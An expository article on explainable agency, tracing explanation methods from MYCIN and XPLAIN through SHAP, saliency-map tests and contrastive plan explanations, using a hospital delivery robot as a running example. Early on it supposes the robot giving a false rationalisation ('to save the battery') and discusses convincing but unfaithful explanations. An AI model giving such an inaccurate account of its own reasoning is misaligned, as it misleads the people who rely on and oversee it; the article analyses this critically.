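# Explainable agency: why research on it is split across AI subfields, and what a shared definition would need

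## What explainable agency is and where the idea came from

Explainable agency is the ability of an AI system that acts over time to give the reasons for what it did. The system may be a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a simulated soldier in a training game. People who work with such a system see a long run of behaviour, and some of it eventually puzzles them, for example when the car leaves the usual road or the robot drops one job and starts another. Explainable agency is part of explainable AI (XAI), which covers all research on making AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Much of XAI concerns learned models that take one input and return one output, such as a diagnosis for a scan. The book *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* treats that work as a separate branch, interpretable machine learning, whose explanations typically go to machine-learning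 experts. It describes explainable agency as covering more AI techniques and a wider audience that includes ordinary users.

### A robot, two corridors and a nurse

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to reach a goal or gain a reward (a number that scores the results of its actions). Some agents make a plan, a sequence of actions worked out in advance to reach a goal. Others follow a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. Both kinds do sequential decision-making, which means making a series of related choices where earlier ones affect later ones. Baier, Keane and colleagues say in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explaining such choices raises problems that explaining a one-off decision does not. An explanation of a diagnosis can point to something in the scan, but a robot may turn left because of a part of the building it has not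 reached yet, or because of something it did ten minutes earlier.

Suppose a hospital robot has to make a delivery and can go by a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor takes 2 minutes if it is clear and 7 if something blocks it. The robot puts the chance of a blockage at p = 0.4, so the expected cost of the short corridor, in minutes, is

(1 − p) × 2 + p × 7 = 2 + 5p = 4.0.

The long corridor always takes 3 minutes, but the robot adds a penalty of 0.5 to that route's cost when the battery is low. The cost is therefore 3 + 0.5b, where b is 1 for a low battery and 0 for a full one. The battery is low today, so the cost is 3.5. The robot takes the long corridor because that route has the lower expected cost (or, equivalently, the higher reward, since reward is the negative of cost).

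A nurse sees this and asks why. The nurse assumes that the short corridor is seldom blocked, say p = 0.1, and that the battery is full. With those figures, the short corridor scores 2.5 and the long one 3.0, where lower is better, so the robot seems to have made a mistake.

If the robot replied, "I went this way to save the battery," a busy nurse might well accept it. But the reply would be false, because the low battery counted against the long corridor and the robot took that route in spite of it. Such an explanation is a rationalisation, a plausible account that does not report what produced the decision. A faithful explanation does report it, and here it would have to mention the estimate of 0.4. The terms come from work on language-processing software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it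 reflects the system's real reasoning. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations will tend to convince people, but nothing guarantees that they match the decision. The paper suggests that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

That component gives a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision by a process separate from the one that made it. Post hoc explanations need not be rationalisations. If the robot keeps an execution trace, a stored record of its observations, decisions and actions, a separate program can read the trace and report the 0.4 correctly. The accuracy of the explanation therefore depends largely on what the agent stores and whether the explanation draws on it. People were building systems around that idea well before anyone spoke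 of explainable agency.

### Programs that replayed their reasoning

The expert systems of the 1970s encoded a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules, and some could show a user which rules they had applied. MYCIN, which advised physicians on treating infections, is the best documented. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that revises a 1977 paper, describes the record MYCIN built during a consultation, called the history tree. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the question MYCIN asked the physician or the rules it tried in pursuing that goal. The node also noted whether each rule succeeded and why any failed.

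MYCIN drew its explanations from this tree. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then displayed its current goal, determining the organism's category, and the rule it was evaluating. It listed the three conditions already established, including a gram-negative stain and a rod shape, and the one still open. It also showed the conclusion that would follow if that condition were met, with a number for the strength of the evidence. Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the goal for which MYCIN needed the category. Typing HOW moved down the tree to show the source of an established fact, which could be another rule or the physician's answer to an earlier question.

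Explanations of this kind are faithful almost by construction. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, accepted this but argued that faithfulness was not enough. Swartout's example was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug and explained itself by translating its own code, and traces of the code's execution, into English. This meant the explanations matched the code, whereas stored text written by a programmer can become wrong if someone changes the code without updating the text. But the translated code was full of record-keeping steps that meant nothing to a physician, and it left out the medical reasoning. The program could report that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when blood calcium was high, but not that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, because the programmer had used that fact to write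 the program without including it in the code. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

In 1979 Swartout sat with medical students and fellows as they ran the program and tried to answer the questions they asked aloud. One wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout could explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can raise sensitivity to the drug, but the program could not. These trials were informal and had no formal analysis, so they don't show how common such questions are, but they do show that a user can want a reason that no trace of the program's steps contains. To fix this, Swartout built XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer wrote the advisor from explicit medical facts and principles and recorded how it did so. The explanations could then draw on the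 principles as well as the steps.

A faithful explanation can still leave out the reason the listener wanted. Later work on expert systems addressed both faithfulness and the listener's needs. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list nine requirements, the first of which is "fidelity". The explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, and the software must compose it from the same knowledge that it uses to solve problems. Most of the other requirements concern the listener, such as answering follow-up questions and adjusting to what the user already knows. The 2020 paper's standard of faithfulness for language-processing software is close to the one Moore and Paris set for expert systems almost thirty years earlier.

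MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor gave advice to physicians, who then acted. The step to systems that act for themselves came from military simulation. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. Johnson thought that traces of rules tended to make poor explanations, for much the same reasons as Swartout. After a mission, Debrief instead recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision and reran the pilot's decision-making on it, disconnected from the simulator. It then removed features of the situation one at a time. If the decision changed when a feature was missing, Debrief included that feature in the explanation. Debrief needed seven such reruns to explain why the pilot had started to use its weapons, and one of the features it identified was that the other aircraft was known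 to be hostile. Although Debrief worked out its explanations after the mission, it used the same decision procedure the pilot had used during the mission, so the reasons it gave were connected to how the decision was made.

A decade later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, added explanation to a US Army training game in which the player commands about 120 simulated soldiers. In the review after a mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what its platoon was doing. The team worried that orders passed through so many layers of software before reaching a soldier that players might stop seeing any link between their commands and the result, or might blame the AI for their own bad plan. Researchers generally credit this project with the phrase "explainable artificial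 intelligence", so the term began with agents, although it is now used mostly for work on learned models.

### The 2017 proposal

The term "explainable agency" comes from a two-page paper by Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They used it for the general ability of autonomous agents to explain their decisions and the reasoning behind them. They thought existing work fell short of this. Expert systems had mostly explained individual decisions. The fighter pilot and the simulated soldiers did act over a whole mission, but they reacted to events using knowledge that people had given them and did not make their own plans.

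Langley and colleagues set the problem out as a task with inputs and outputs. The agent starts with a complex set of objectives that require activity over an extended time, and with background knowledge about the categories, relations and activities that bear on them. From these it has to produce

- records of the decisions it made while it generated its plan, carried it out and monitored it;
- summary reports of its mental and physical activities, in terms people can follow;
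- understandable answers to questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

They imagined a debriefing in which a robot that had received orders and completed its mission with little or no contact would report to a supervisor and answer questions. They judged this far harder than explaining each choice as it is made, which is what a recommender system does.

An agent needs four abilities to do the task, and the hospital robot can illustrate each of them.

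1. The agent can explain decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected of each and why it chose as it did. The robot would name both corridors and give their expected costs, 4.0 and 3.5.
2. It can report which actions it carried out, at whatever level of detail suits the listener, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans. "I delivered the medicine by the long corridor" might do for the nurse, where an engineer would want every turn.
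3. It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. If the robot had met a locked door and turned back, it should be able to give its reasons for doing so, suggest what would have been better in hindsight, and describe what it would have done had the door been open.
4. It can communicate all this in human concepts. Its internal code may use any notation it likes, but the nurse should hear about beliefs, goals and familiar activities.

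Langley and colleagues also proposed three components that such an agent must have. The first is a way to represent its choices, and its criteria for making them, in terms that support explanation. The second is an episodic memory, in effect a detailed execution trace that includes the options it rejected and why. The third is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and report it intelligibly. They knew of no system that had all four abilities, but they thought that most of the technology already existed in one part of AI or another.

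This definition is more exact than "the AI can explain itself", but it is also narrower than it looks. Langley and colleagues assume an agent that plans by searching through possible courses of action. Such an agent considers alternatives, so it has something to record. An agent that follows a learned policy may go directly from situation to action without comparing alternatives, and then it is unclear what the first ability would mean. None of the four abilities explicitly requires the agent's account to be faithful. The definition relies on the episodic memory for that, because the memory supplies the content of the answers. For evaluation, the paper relies on people's ratings of how clear and suitable the answers are, their trust in the agent, and their success at predicting what it will do next. The robot's false explanation about saving its battery could score well on clarity and trust,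 at least for a while. Prediction is a better check, since a nurse who accepted the explanation would expect the robot to take the short corridor when its battery was full, and at p = 0.4 it would not. Langley and others have since offered revised definitions.

### The claim that the research is disjoint

In 2022 AAAI, one of the main general conferences in AI research, hosted a workshop on explainable agency. Its organisers, Silvia Tulli, Prashan Madumal, Mark Keane and David Aha, took their description of the subject from the 2017 paper. They wrote that explanation had received "substantial but disjoint attention" in machine learning, planning, intelligent agents and several other subareas of AI. They said researchers in these subareas had interacted little, and had done even less to share sound methods for testing explanations on people. The organisers believed this had made development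 uneven, and they hoped to help by encouraging a shared definition of explainable agency and making researchers more aware of one another's work.

According to the workshop's description in the AAAI (2023) programme, most work on XAI had concentrated on opaque learned models, giving less attention to interactive agents that explain their decisions. The workshop accepted 15 of 34 submissions. In their report on the conference's workshops, Aha, Alderucci and colleagues write that both of its panels remarked that recent research had moved forward, perhaps without drawing enough on older fields such as expert systems and planning. The closing discussion dealt with the need for a unified evaluation framework. This is separate from the need for a shared definition, because two groups could agree on what explainable agency is and still test it in ways that can't be compared.

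The organisers knew the field well, but they stated the problem in a workshop invitation and gave no count of citations or methods to support it. Baier and colleagues have since written of subareas with their own focuses and blind spots, but Keane and Tulli are among the five authors, so this is not fully independent support. Even if the subfields are separate, they might not be worse off for it if they are working on different problems. If they are worse off, the cause might be something a shared definition would not fix, such as funding or the lack of common tests.

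The nurse's question illustrates how different those problems are. A machine learning researcher would typically ask which inputs produced the output "long corridor", and how much the blockage estimate and the battery reading each contributed. A researcher in automated planning would ask why the robot chose this route rather than the short one, and where the nurse's picture of the task differs from the robot's. A researcher on intelligent agents would ask which beliefs and goals the robot acted on, and the answer might be that it thought a blockage was fairly likely and wanted to deliver on time. All three answers can be faithful, and they draw on the same few numbers, but only the planning researcher's would be sure to take account of the nurse's belief that p is 0.1.

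## Explanation in machine learning: which inputs produced this output

A machine learning researcher would usually treat the robot's choice of corridor as one output, a single number that a function computes from one set of inputs, called features.

The robot has two features, the estimated chance of a blockage, p, and the battery reading, b. Subtracting the cost of the long corridor from the cost of the short one gives a score,

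s = (2 + 5p) − (3 + 0.5b) = 5p − 1 − 0.5b,

and the robot takes the long corridor when s is above zero. Today s is 0.5, and with the nurse's figures it would be −0.5. In most of the systems that researchers study, a trained neural network takes the place of this formula and may have thousands of inputs. The formula is useful because anyone can check a method's answer against it by hand.

Most of the people who ask for this sort of explanation are building the system. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) sorts those with an interest in the subject into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Developers want explanations for testing and debugging, while users, who write little of the research literature, want them to decide whether to act on an output. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley,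 Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) compares the current methods to a good debugging tool, which generally takes some expertise to use and is not intended for a user such as a nurse.

### Interpretability and explanation

Researchers in this area have never agreed on their main terms. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covered several different ideas. Lipton sorted these under two headings, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, and it comes in three forms:

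- simulatability, which means that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time;
- decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning;
- algorithmic transparency, which means that people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it will settle on a single solution.

The robot's formula is simulatable because a nurse could work it out with a pencil, and decomposable because every number in it stands for minutes or a probability. Simple types of model don't always have these properties. Lipton points out that a linear model with a great many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

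Lipton argued that post hoc explanations give people useful information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. He warned that developers who tune these explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones, which is the same problem as rationalisation.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system to people in terms they can understand. They add that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their definition depends on a term they do not formally define. They are more definite about why people need interpretability. Some aims, such as safety or fairness, are too hard to specify completely, so nobody can test a system against them directly, and people examine its reasoning instead.

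It is also unclear what counts as the explanation. Many methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one and call the simple model an explanation, whereas philosophers of science use the word for a statement of what caused something. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating the simple model as a tool from which people can derive such statements. He also separates global methods, which aim to explain a whole model, from local ones, which aim to explain particular outputs. The nurse's question is a local one. The terms are still unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability ill-defined and relies instead on Lipton's three forms of transparency.

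Feature attribution, the most popular local approach, avoids much of this because it only scores how much each feature contributed to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes feature attribution from interpretability, which it treats as a property of a model, and from explanation, which it treats as a much wider category.

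### Dividing an output among the inputs

The best-known attribution scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and showed that only one solution within a broad class of attribution methods has a certain set of desirable properties.

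The calculation starts from a baseline, a set of input values to compare today's values with. For any group S of features, let v(S) be the output when the features in S have today's values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i, where d is the number of features, is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i switches from its baseline value to today's. The first is a weight. If the features switch over one at a time in a random order, it is the chance that exactly the features in S have switched before i does. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature i makes, over all possible orders.

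With the nurse's figures as the baseline, the robot has four cases to work out.

| Features at today's values | p | b | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Blockage estimate only | 0.4 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Battery only | 0.1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1 | +0.5 |

Switching the blockage estimate raises the score by 1.5 whether it is switched first (from −0.5 to +1.0) or second (from −1.0 to +0.5), so its Shapley value is +1.5. By the same reasoning, the battery's is −0.5, and the two add up to the total change of +1.0. The battery's negative value is enough to show that the robot's claim that it took the long corridor to save the battery is false.

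The averaging matters only when features interact. Suppose a low battery also doubled the delay from a blockage, so the score became 5p(1 + b) − 1 − 0.5b. Switching the blockage estimate would add 1.5 if it were switched before the battery state and 3.0 if after, so its Shapley value would be the average, 2.25. The battery's would be +0.75. Neither Shapley value is the effect of a single change the robot could undergo, so both are harder to put into words.

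The choice of baseline matters even for the simple formula. A porter who thinks the short corridor is blocked half the time would supply a baseline of p = 0.5 and b = 0, where the score is 1.5. Against that baseline the blockage estimate gets −0.5, so it counted against the long corridor. Both answers are correct, because the nurse and the porter are comparing the robot's estimate with different baseline estimates. In practice nobody asks the listener for a baseline. Common baselines, according to Sarpong and Commey, include setting every feature to zero, the average of the data, and samples from the training data. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report these with the scores.

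*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a different method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near one input. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the scores. For the robot, they would be about 5 for the blockage estimate and −0.5 for the battery. The 5 is the amount by which s would rise per unit of p, whereas the Shapley value of 1.5 is that rate multiplied by p's difference of 0.3 from the baseline. Someone who compared the two sets of scores without knowing this might think the methods disagreed.

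A saliency map applies the idea of a rate to images. It usually shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel, as a picture in which the influential regions stand out. Lipton cautions that the map holds only for that exact image, and that changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Integrated Gradients, a related method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. On the robot's formula, it gives +1.5 and −0.5, the same as Shapley values.

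### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation describes the input closest to the actual one for which the model would have given a different result. With a low battery, the robot's score is 5p − 1.5, which reaches zero at p = 0.3, so the explanation is that the robot would have taken the short corridor if it had put the chance of a blockage below 0.3. Changing the battery reading would not lead to a different choice, because a full battery raises the score to 1.0.

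"Closest" needs a measure of distance, and the choice isn't obvious when features have different units. If changing either feature had been enough, someone would have had to decide whether lowering a probability by 0.1 is a smaller change than charging a battery.

People affected by a decision often want to know what they could do about it, a question that researchers call recourse. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help. A counterfactual shows how the model would respond to a higher score, and a developer can confirm it by running the model on the changed input. But it doesn't show whether the applicant can raise the score, or how the nurse could make the corridor clearer.

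### Tests of the methods

The methods agree on the robot's formula once we allow for what each one measures. Nobody can check a large neural network by hand, so researchers have devised indirect tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish tests in which experts use explanations in their real work, tests in which ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation, and formal tests without people. The main tests of attribution methods have been formal, so they provide evidence about whether the scores are accurate, but not about whether anyone understands them.

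In an early and influential paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps did not change even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising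 the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the output, but the outline of a bird was still visible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The original failure still shows that a map can look convincing and contain almost no information about the network, but it doesn't prove that the method is always useless.

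Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, went further and proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. If the model could be any function in a rich enough class, such as the class of moderately sized neural networks, no rule for reading these scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing about how the model behaves near the current input, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output.

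A one-feature version of the robot shows why. Suppose the battery is full and a trained network has replaced the formula, but still gives −0.5 at p = 0.1 and +1.0 at p = 0.4. Completeness requires the score for the blockage estimate to be +1.5, whatever the network outputs at other values of p. The output might peak at p = 0.35 and be falling at p = 0.4. The nurse would expect from the +1.5 that a higher estimate would favour the long corridor more strongly, but a slightly higher one would favour it less.

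This is a worst-case result, and attribution scores might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time and rerunning the network, then tried to predict those answers from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is why the methods succeed on the robot's formula. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model many times to find out. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes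 roughly 20,000 runs.

Developers also often want to know whether a model has learned a shortcut. In a well-known case, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on pictures of horses, and researchers took this as evidence that such methods can reveal what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that inference with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, they put a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, making it a useful clue. In another they put it on half of each, so it was no clue, and in a third they left it out. The networks trained with the useful watermark learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue.

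Regardless of how the network had been trained, all five methods gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3% of the variation, while its presence in the test picture explained at least 45%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to whatever is visually prominent.

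That conclusion needs some care, because a high score for a useless watermark can still be faithful to the network. A network that never saw a watermark in training may still react to one. These networks did to some extent, as their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the pictures where most dogs had watermarks. The study is clearer evidence against inferring from a highlighted feature that a network has learned a shortcut. It covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the methods work on tabular data.

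*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with tabular data, which is that SHAP can give different explanations of the same output. With d features, calculating an exact Shapley value for each one requires 2^(d−1) groups of features, or more than 500 million when d is 30. SHAP programs therefore estimate the value from a sample of groups, and they usually fill in the missing features from a sample of the data. The team reran SHAP five times on the same model and input, each time with a new sample of 100 rows. On a large credit dataset with one type of neural network, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between two runs. On two small datasets, it stayed the same in about 96% of runs. The scores changed little, but a small change can reorder features with similar scores. This matters to a rejected loan applicant,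 who is likely to see only the top few reasons.

Switching to another method doesn't generally solve this problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best under all conditions. A developer can use attributions to decide what to investigate, then check by changing the input and running the model again. Showing a single list of scores to someone who can't run that check is much harder to justify.

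### What a correct attribution leaves out

None of these problems affects the robot, because its score is a simple sum. The values +1.5 and −0.5 are exactly right for the nurse's baseline, and the choice flips at exactly 0.3. However, these numbers still leave out much of the answer.

The score contains almost no information about the alternatives. It is the difference between two costs, 4.0 and 3.5, and would be the same if they were 40.0 and 39.5. If the robot had also considered using the lift and ruled it out, s would not show that. Langley and colleagues, by contrast, want an agent to report the options it considered and what it expected of each.

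The attribution also omits what the robot expects to happen. The robot avoids the short corridor because a blockage would add 5 minutes to its trip, and this prediction appears in the formula as the 5 in front of p. The 5 gets no score because it is part of the function rather than an input. The attribution omits events before the decision as well. The robot might have raised its estimate to 0.4 after finding a bed parked in the corridor that morning, but the attribution starts with the 0.4.

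The goal is missing for a similar reason. The formula counts minutes because the robot is supposed to deliver quickly, and it adds 0.5 for a low battery because someone decided battery charge was worth that much. If the hospital raised this penalty to 1.5, the long corridor's total would rise to 4.5 and the robot would take the short one. A search for the smallest change to the inputs would never find this change, although it may be the one the hospital is best able to make.

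The penalty and the delay could be made inputs, and for the robot that would work, but a researcher would need to know in advance that they matter and have them as separate numbers. A network that has learned its behaviour from rewards may not contain a number for the battery penalty. The methods were also developed around a different kind of system. Lipton mainly considers supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers, and leaves aside learning from rewards, although the paper's saliency map comes from a network trained on rewards.

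Dazeley and colleagues make the same complaint about explanations that account for one decision from one piece of data, and illustrate it with a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The car may have failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, kept to its lane for an approaching exit, or predicted that the person would give way. A saliency map of the camera image might help an investigator understand a recognition failure, but it would not reveal either of the other causes.

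## Explanation in automated planning: why this plan and not another

A planner works from an explicit model of the task, so it keeps most of the information that a feature attribution leaves out. The model contains the initial facts, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that hold afterwards. A search program then looks for a low-cost sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The hospital robot's model might contain four actions.

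| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the medicine | At the pharmacy | Has the medicine | 0 |
| Take the short corridor | At the pharmacy | At the ward | 4.0 |
| Take the long corridor | At the pharmacy | At the ward | 3.5 |
| Hand over the medicine | At the ward, has the medicine | Medicine delivered | 0 |

Classical planning, the simplest kind, has no probabilities, so the table uses the robot's expected costs as fixed values. The plan with the lowest total cost, 3.5, is to load the medicine, take the long corridor and hand the medicine over.

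Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argued that such models make planning well suited to providing explanations. By convention, a planning model describes what actions do, not how to choose between them. People can therefore discuss the model without knowing how the search works, and the planner can use it to work out what would have happened under a different plan. Fox and colleagues did not want planners to describe their search. Many planners choose actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, but telling someone that an action brought the robot closer to its goal explains almost nothing.

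### What each action is for

The simplest question about a plan is what a particular step contributes to it. Some planners record this in causal links as they build the plan. A causal link s →ₚ s′ means that step s produces a fact p that the later step s′ needs, and that no step in between undoes p. In the robot's plan, a link runs from loading the medicine to handing it over, because the robot must have the medicine before it can hand it over. Baier and colleagues trace the idea to planners of around 1990 that adapted old plans to new problems. Many of these planners stored an account of why each plan was valid, and one well-known form was called a validation structure.

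*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) explains a step in a plan by using causal links to prove that the step is necessary. A step is necessary if it achieves part of the goal, if it produces something that another necessary step needs, or if it belongs to a larger task that is itself necessary. In one example, a plan for emailing a photo from a phone, opening the album is necessary because it allows the user to select a picture. Selecting a picture is necessary for pressing the button that sends it by email, and pressing the button is part of sending the picture, which was the original request. Each line of a proof follows from the plan or from the record of how the planner built it, so the explanations are always valid if the planner is sound.

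However, "necessary" here means only that this plan relies on the step. The proof for the long corridor doesn't answer the nurse's question, because the short corridor also gets the robot to the ward and the same proof would have justified taking it.

Causal links are more useful when an action comes long before its purpose. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to meet peak demand in the evening, when the network would have been too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An operator who saw only this action could easily have taken it for a mistake.

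The links also help an agent decide whether a surprise matters. Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014), in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, built an assistant that guides people through connecting a home theatre. After each step, it compares the state of the equipment with what it expected, and it replans only if a remaining step depends on something that has changed. This check could explain why an agent needs to replan at a given moment or why it doesn't, which are two more of the questions that Fox and colleagues wanted planners to answer.

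Bercher and colleagues tested the explanations on 59 people, who connected the devices by following a fixed series of instructions. At two points, 30 of them also saw an explanation of what a step was for, such as carrying the video signal from the disc player to the television. Their confidence that they had connected everything correctly averaged 4.50 out of 5, against 4.66 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison group was so close to the maximum that there was little room for improvement. Participants had not asked for the explanations, and anyone in doubt could have turned the equipment on to check. Confidence was also a poor measure of success, because some participants were certain of their work even though they had forgotten to connect some cables.

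### Forcing the alternative and replanning

Fox and colleagues point out that "why did you do that?" often means "why didn't you do what I would have done?" This is a request for a contrastive explanation, and many philosophers and psychologists think most why-questions are of this kind. Fox and colleagues propose simulating the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the action the person had in mind, and planning again from there. For the nurse, the robot would insert the move through the short corridor and report that the total cost of the delivery would rise from 3.5 to 4.0.

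The planner may undo the person's suggestion. If the robot's model let it turn round, the new plan might be to enter the short corridor, come straight back and take the long one. Forbidding the planner to return to the point of the dispute doesn't fully solve this, since it could still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. Fox and colleagues suggest giving the person the costs of the two routes in that case.

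*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a more flexible approach that turns the question into a constraint on the whole plan and lets people ask a series of questions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) define the approach in full in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Let Π be the planner's model and φ a condition that the person expected the plan to meet, such as "uses the short corridor". Every plan for the restricted model, Π × φ, is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. The original planner solves the restricted model, and the person sees the new plan beside the original one.

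The running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, store pallets in about 20 minutes. Tom sets up a shelf 8 minutes into the plan, although Jerry has nothing to put on it until near the end. A user might ask why Tom doesn't do this at least 8 minutes later. In a plan with that delay, Tom is still at the shelf when Jerry needs to get there, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later. The user might never have thought of this problem, and a list of causal links would not reveal it.

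To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three settings. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. The team's seven types of contrastive question covered about 90% of the total. In the largest group, with 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan at all. These questions count as contrastive only because the alternative is to leave the action out. The result may also depend on how well people know the task. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing an agent in the game StarCraft, in which over 70% of questions were "what" questions, many of them about information the players couldn't see.

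Replanning is practical, at least on standard test problems. The team generated 840 questions at random, and answering one typically took less than 4 seconds longer than making the original plan. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the questions. On the harder problems, the forced alternative was often better than the original plan, because the planner had not found the best plan. A contrastive question can therefore show that the person was right, which a method that only justifies the original plan cannot do.

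A failure to find an alternative is harder to interpret. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities such as speed. In one example, a user asks why a car's plan includes slowing down. The planner finds no plan without that action, and the user concludes that none exists. But no general procedure can decide whether a problem of this kind has a solution, so the planner may have missed a valid plan. The paper acknowledges that the explanation may therefore be incorrect. An accurate report would be that the planner searched for an alternative and found none.

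Krarup and colleagues also had 20 volunteers use their system to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the original and alternative plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is so small for 20 people that it suggests the test treated each person's answers to different items as independent, which would overstate the evidence. Both groups saw alternative plans, so the trial is evidence for highlighting the differences, not for contrastive explanation itself. It also measured satisfaction rather than how well people understood the plan.

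*Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues' report of a 2024 seminar, includes Claudia Goldman's summary of a much larger study. More than 800 people experienced simulated automated driving with messages about the car's next action, about alternatives, or about the value of what it was doing. Understanding and trust rose significantly among participants who were over 60, had no initial distrust and had used automated driving features before. The summary gives no separate result for the contrastive messages. The planning researchers at the seminar proposed a more demanding test of understanding, which none of the trials described here used. It checks whether people can explain a solution to someone else or work through a similar problem themselves.

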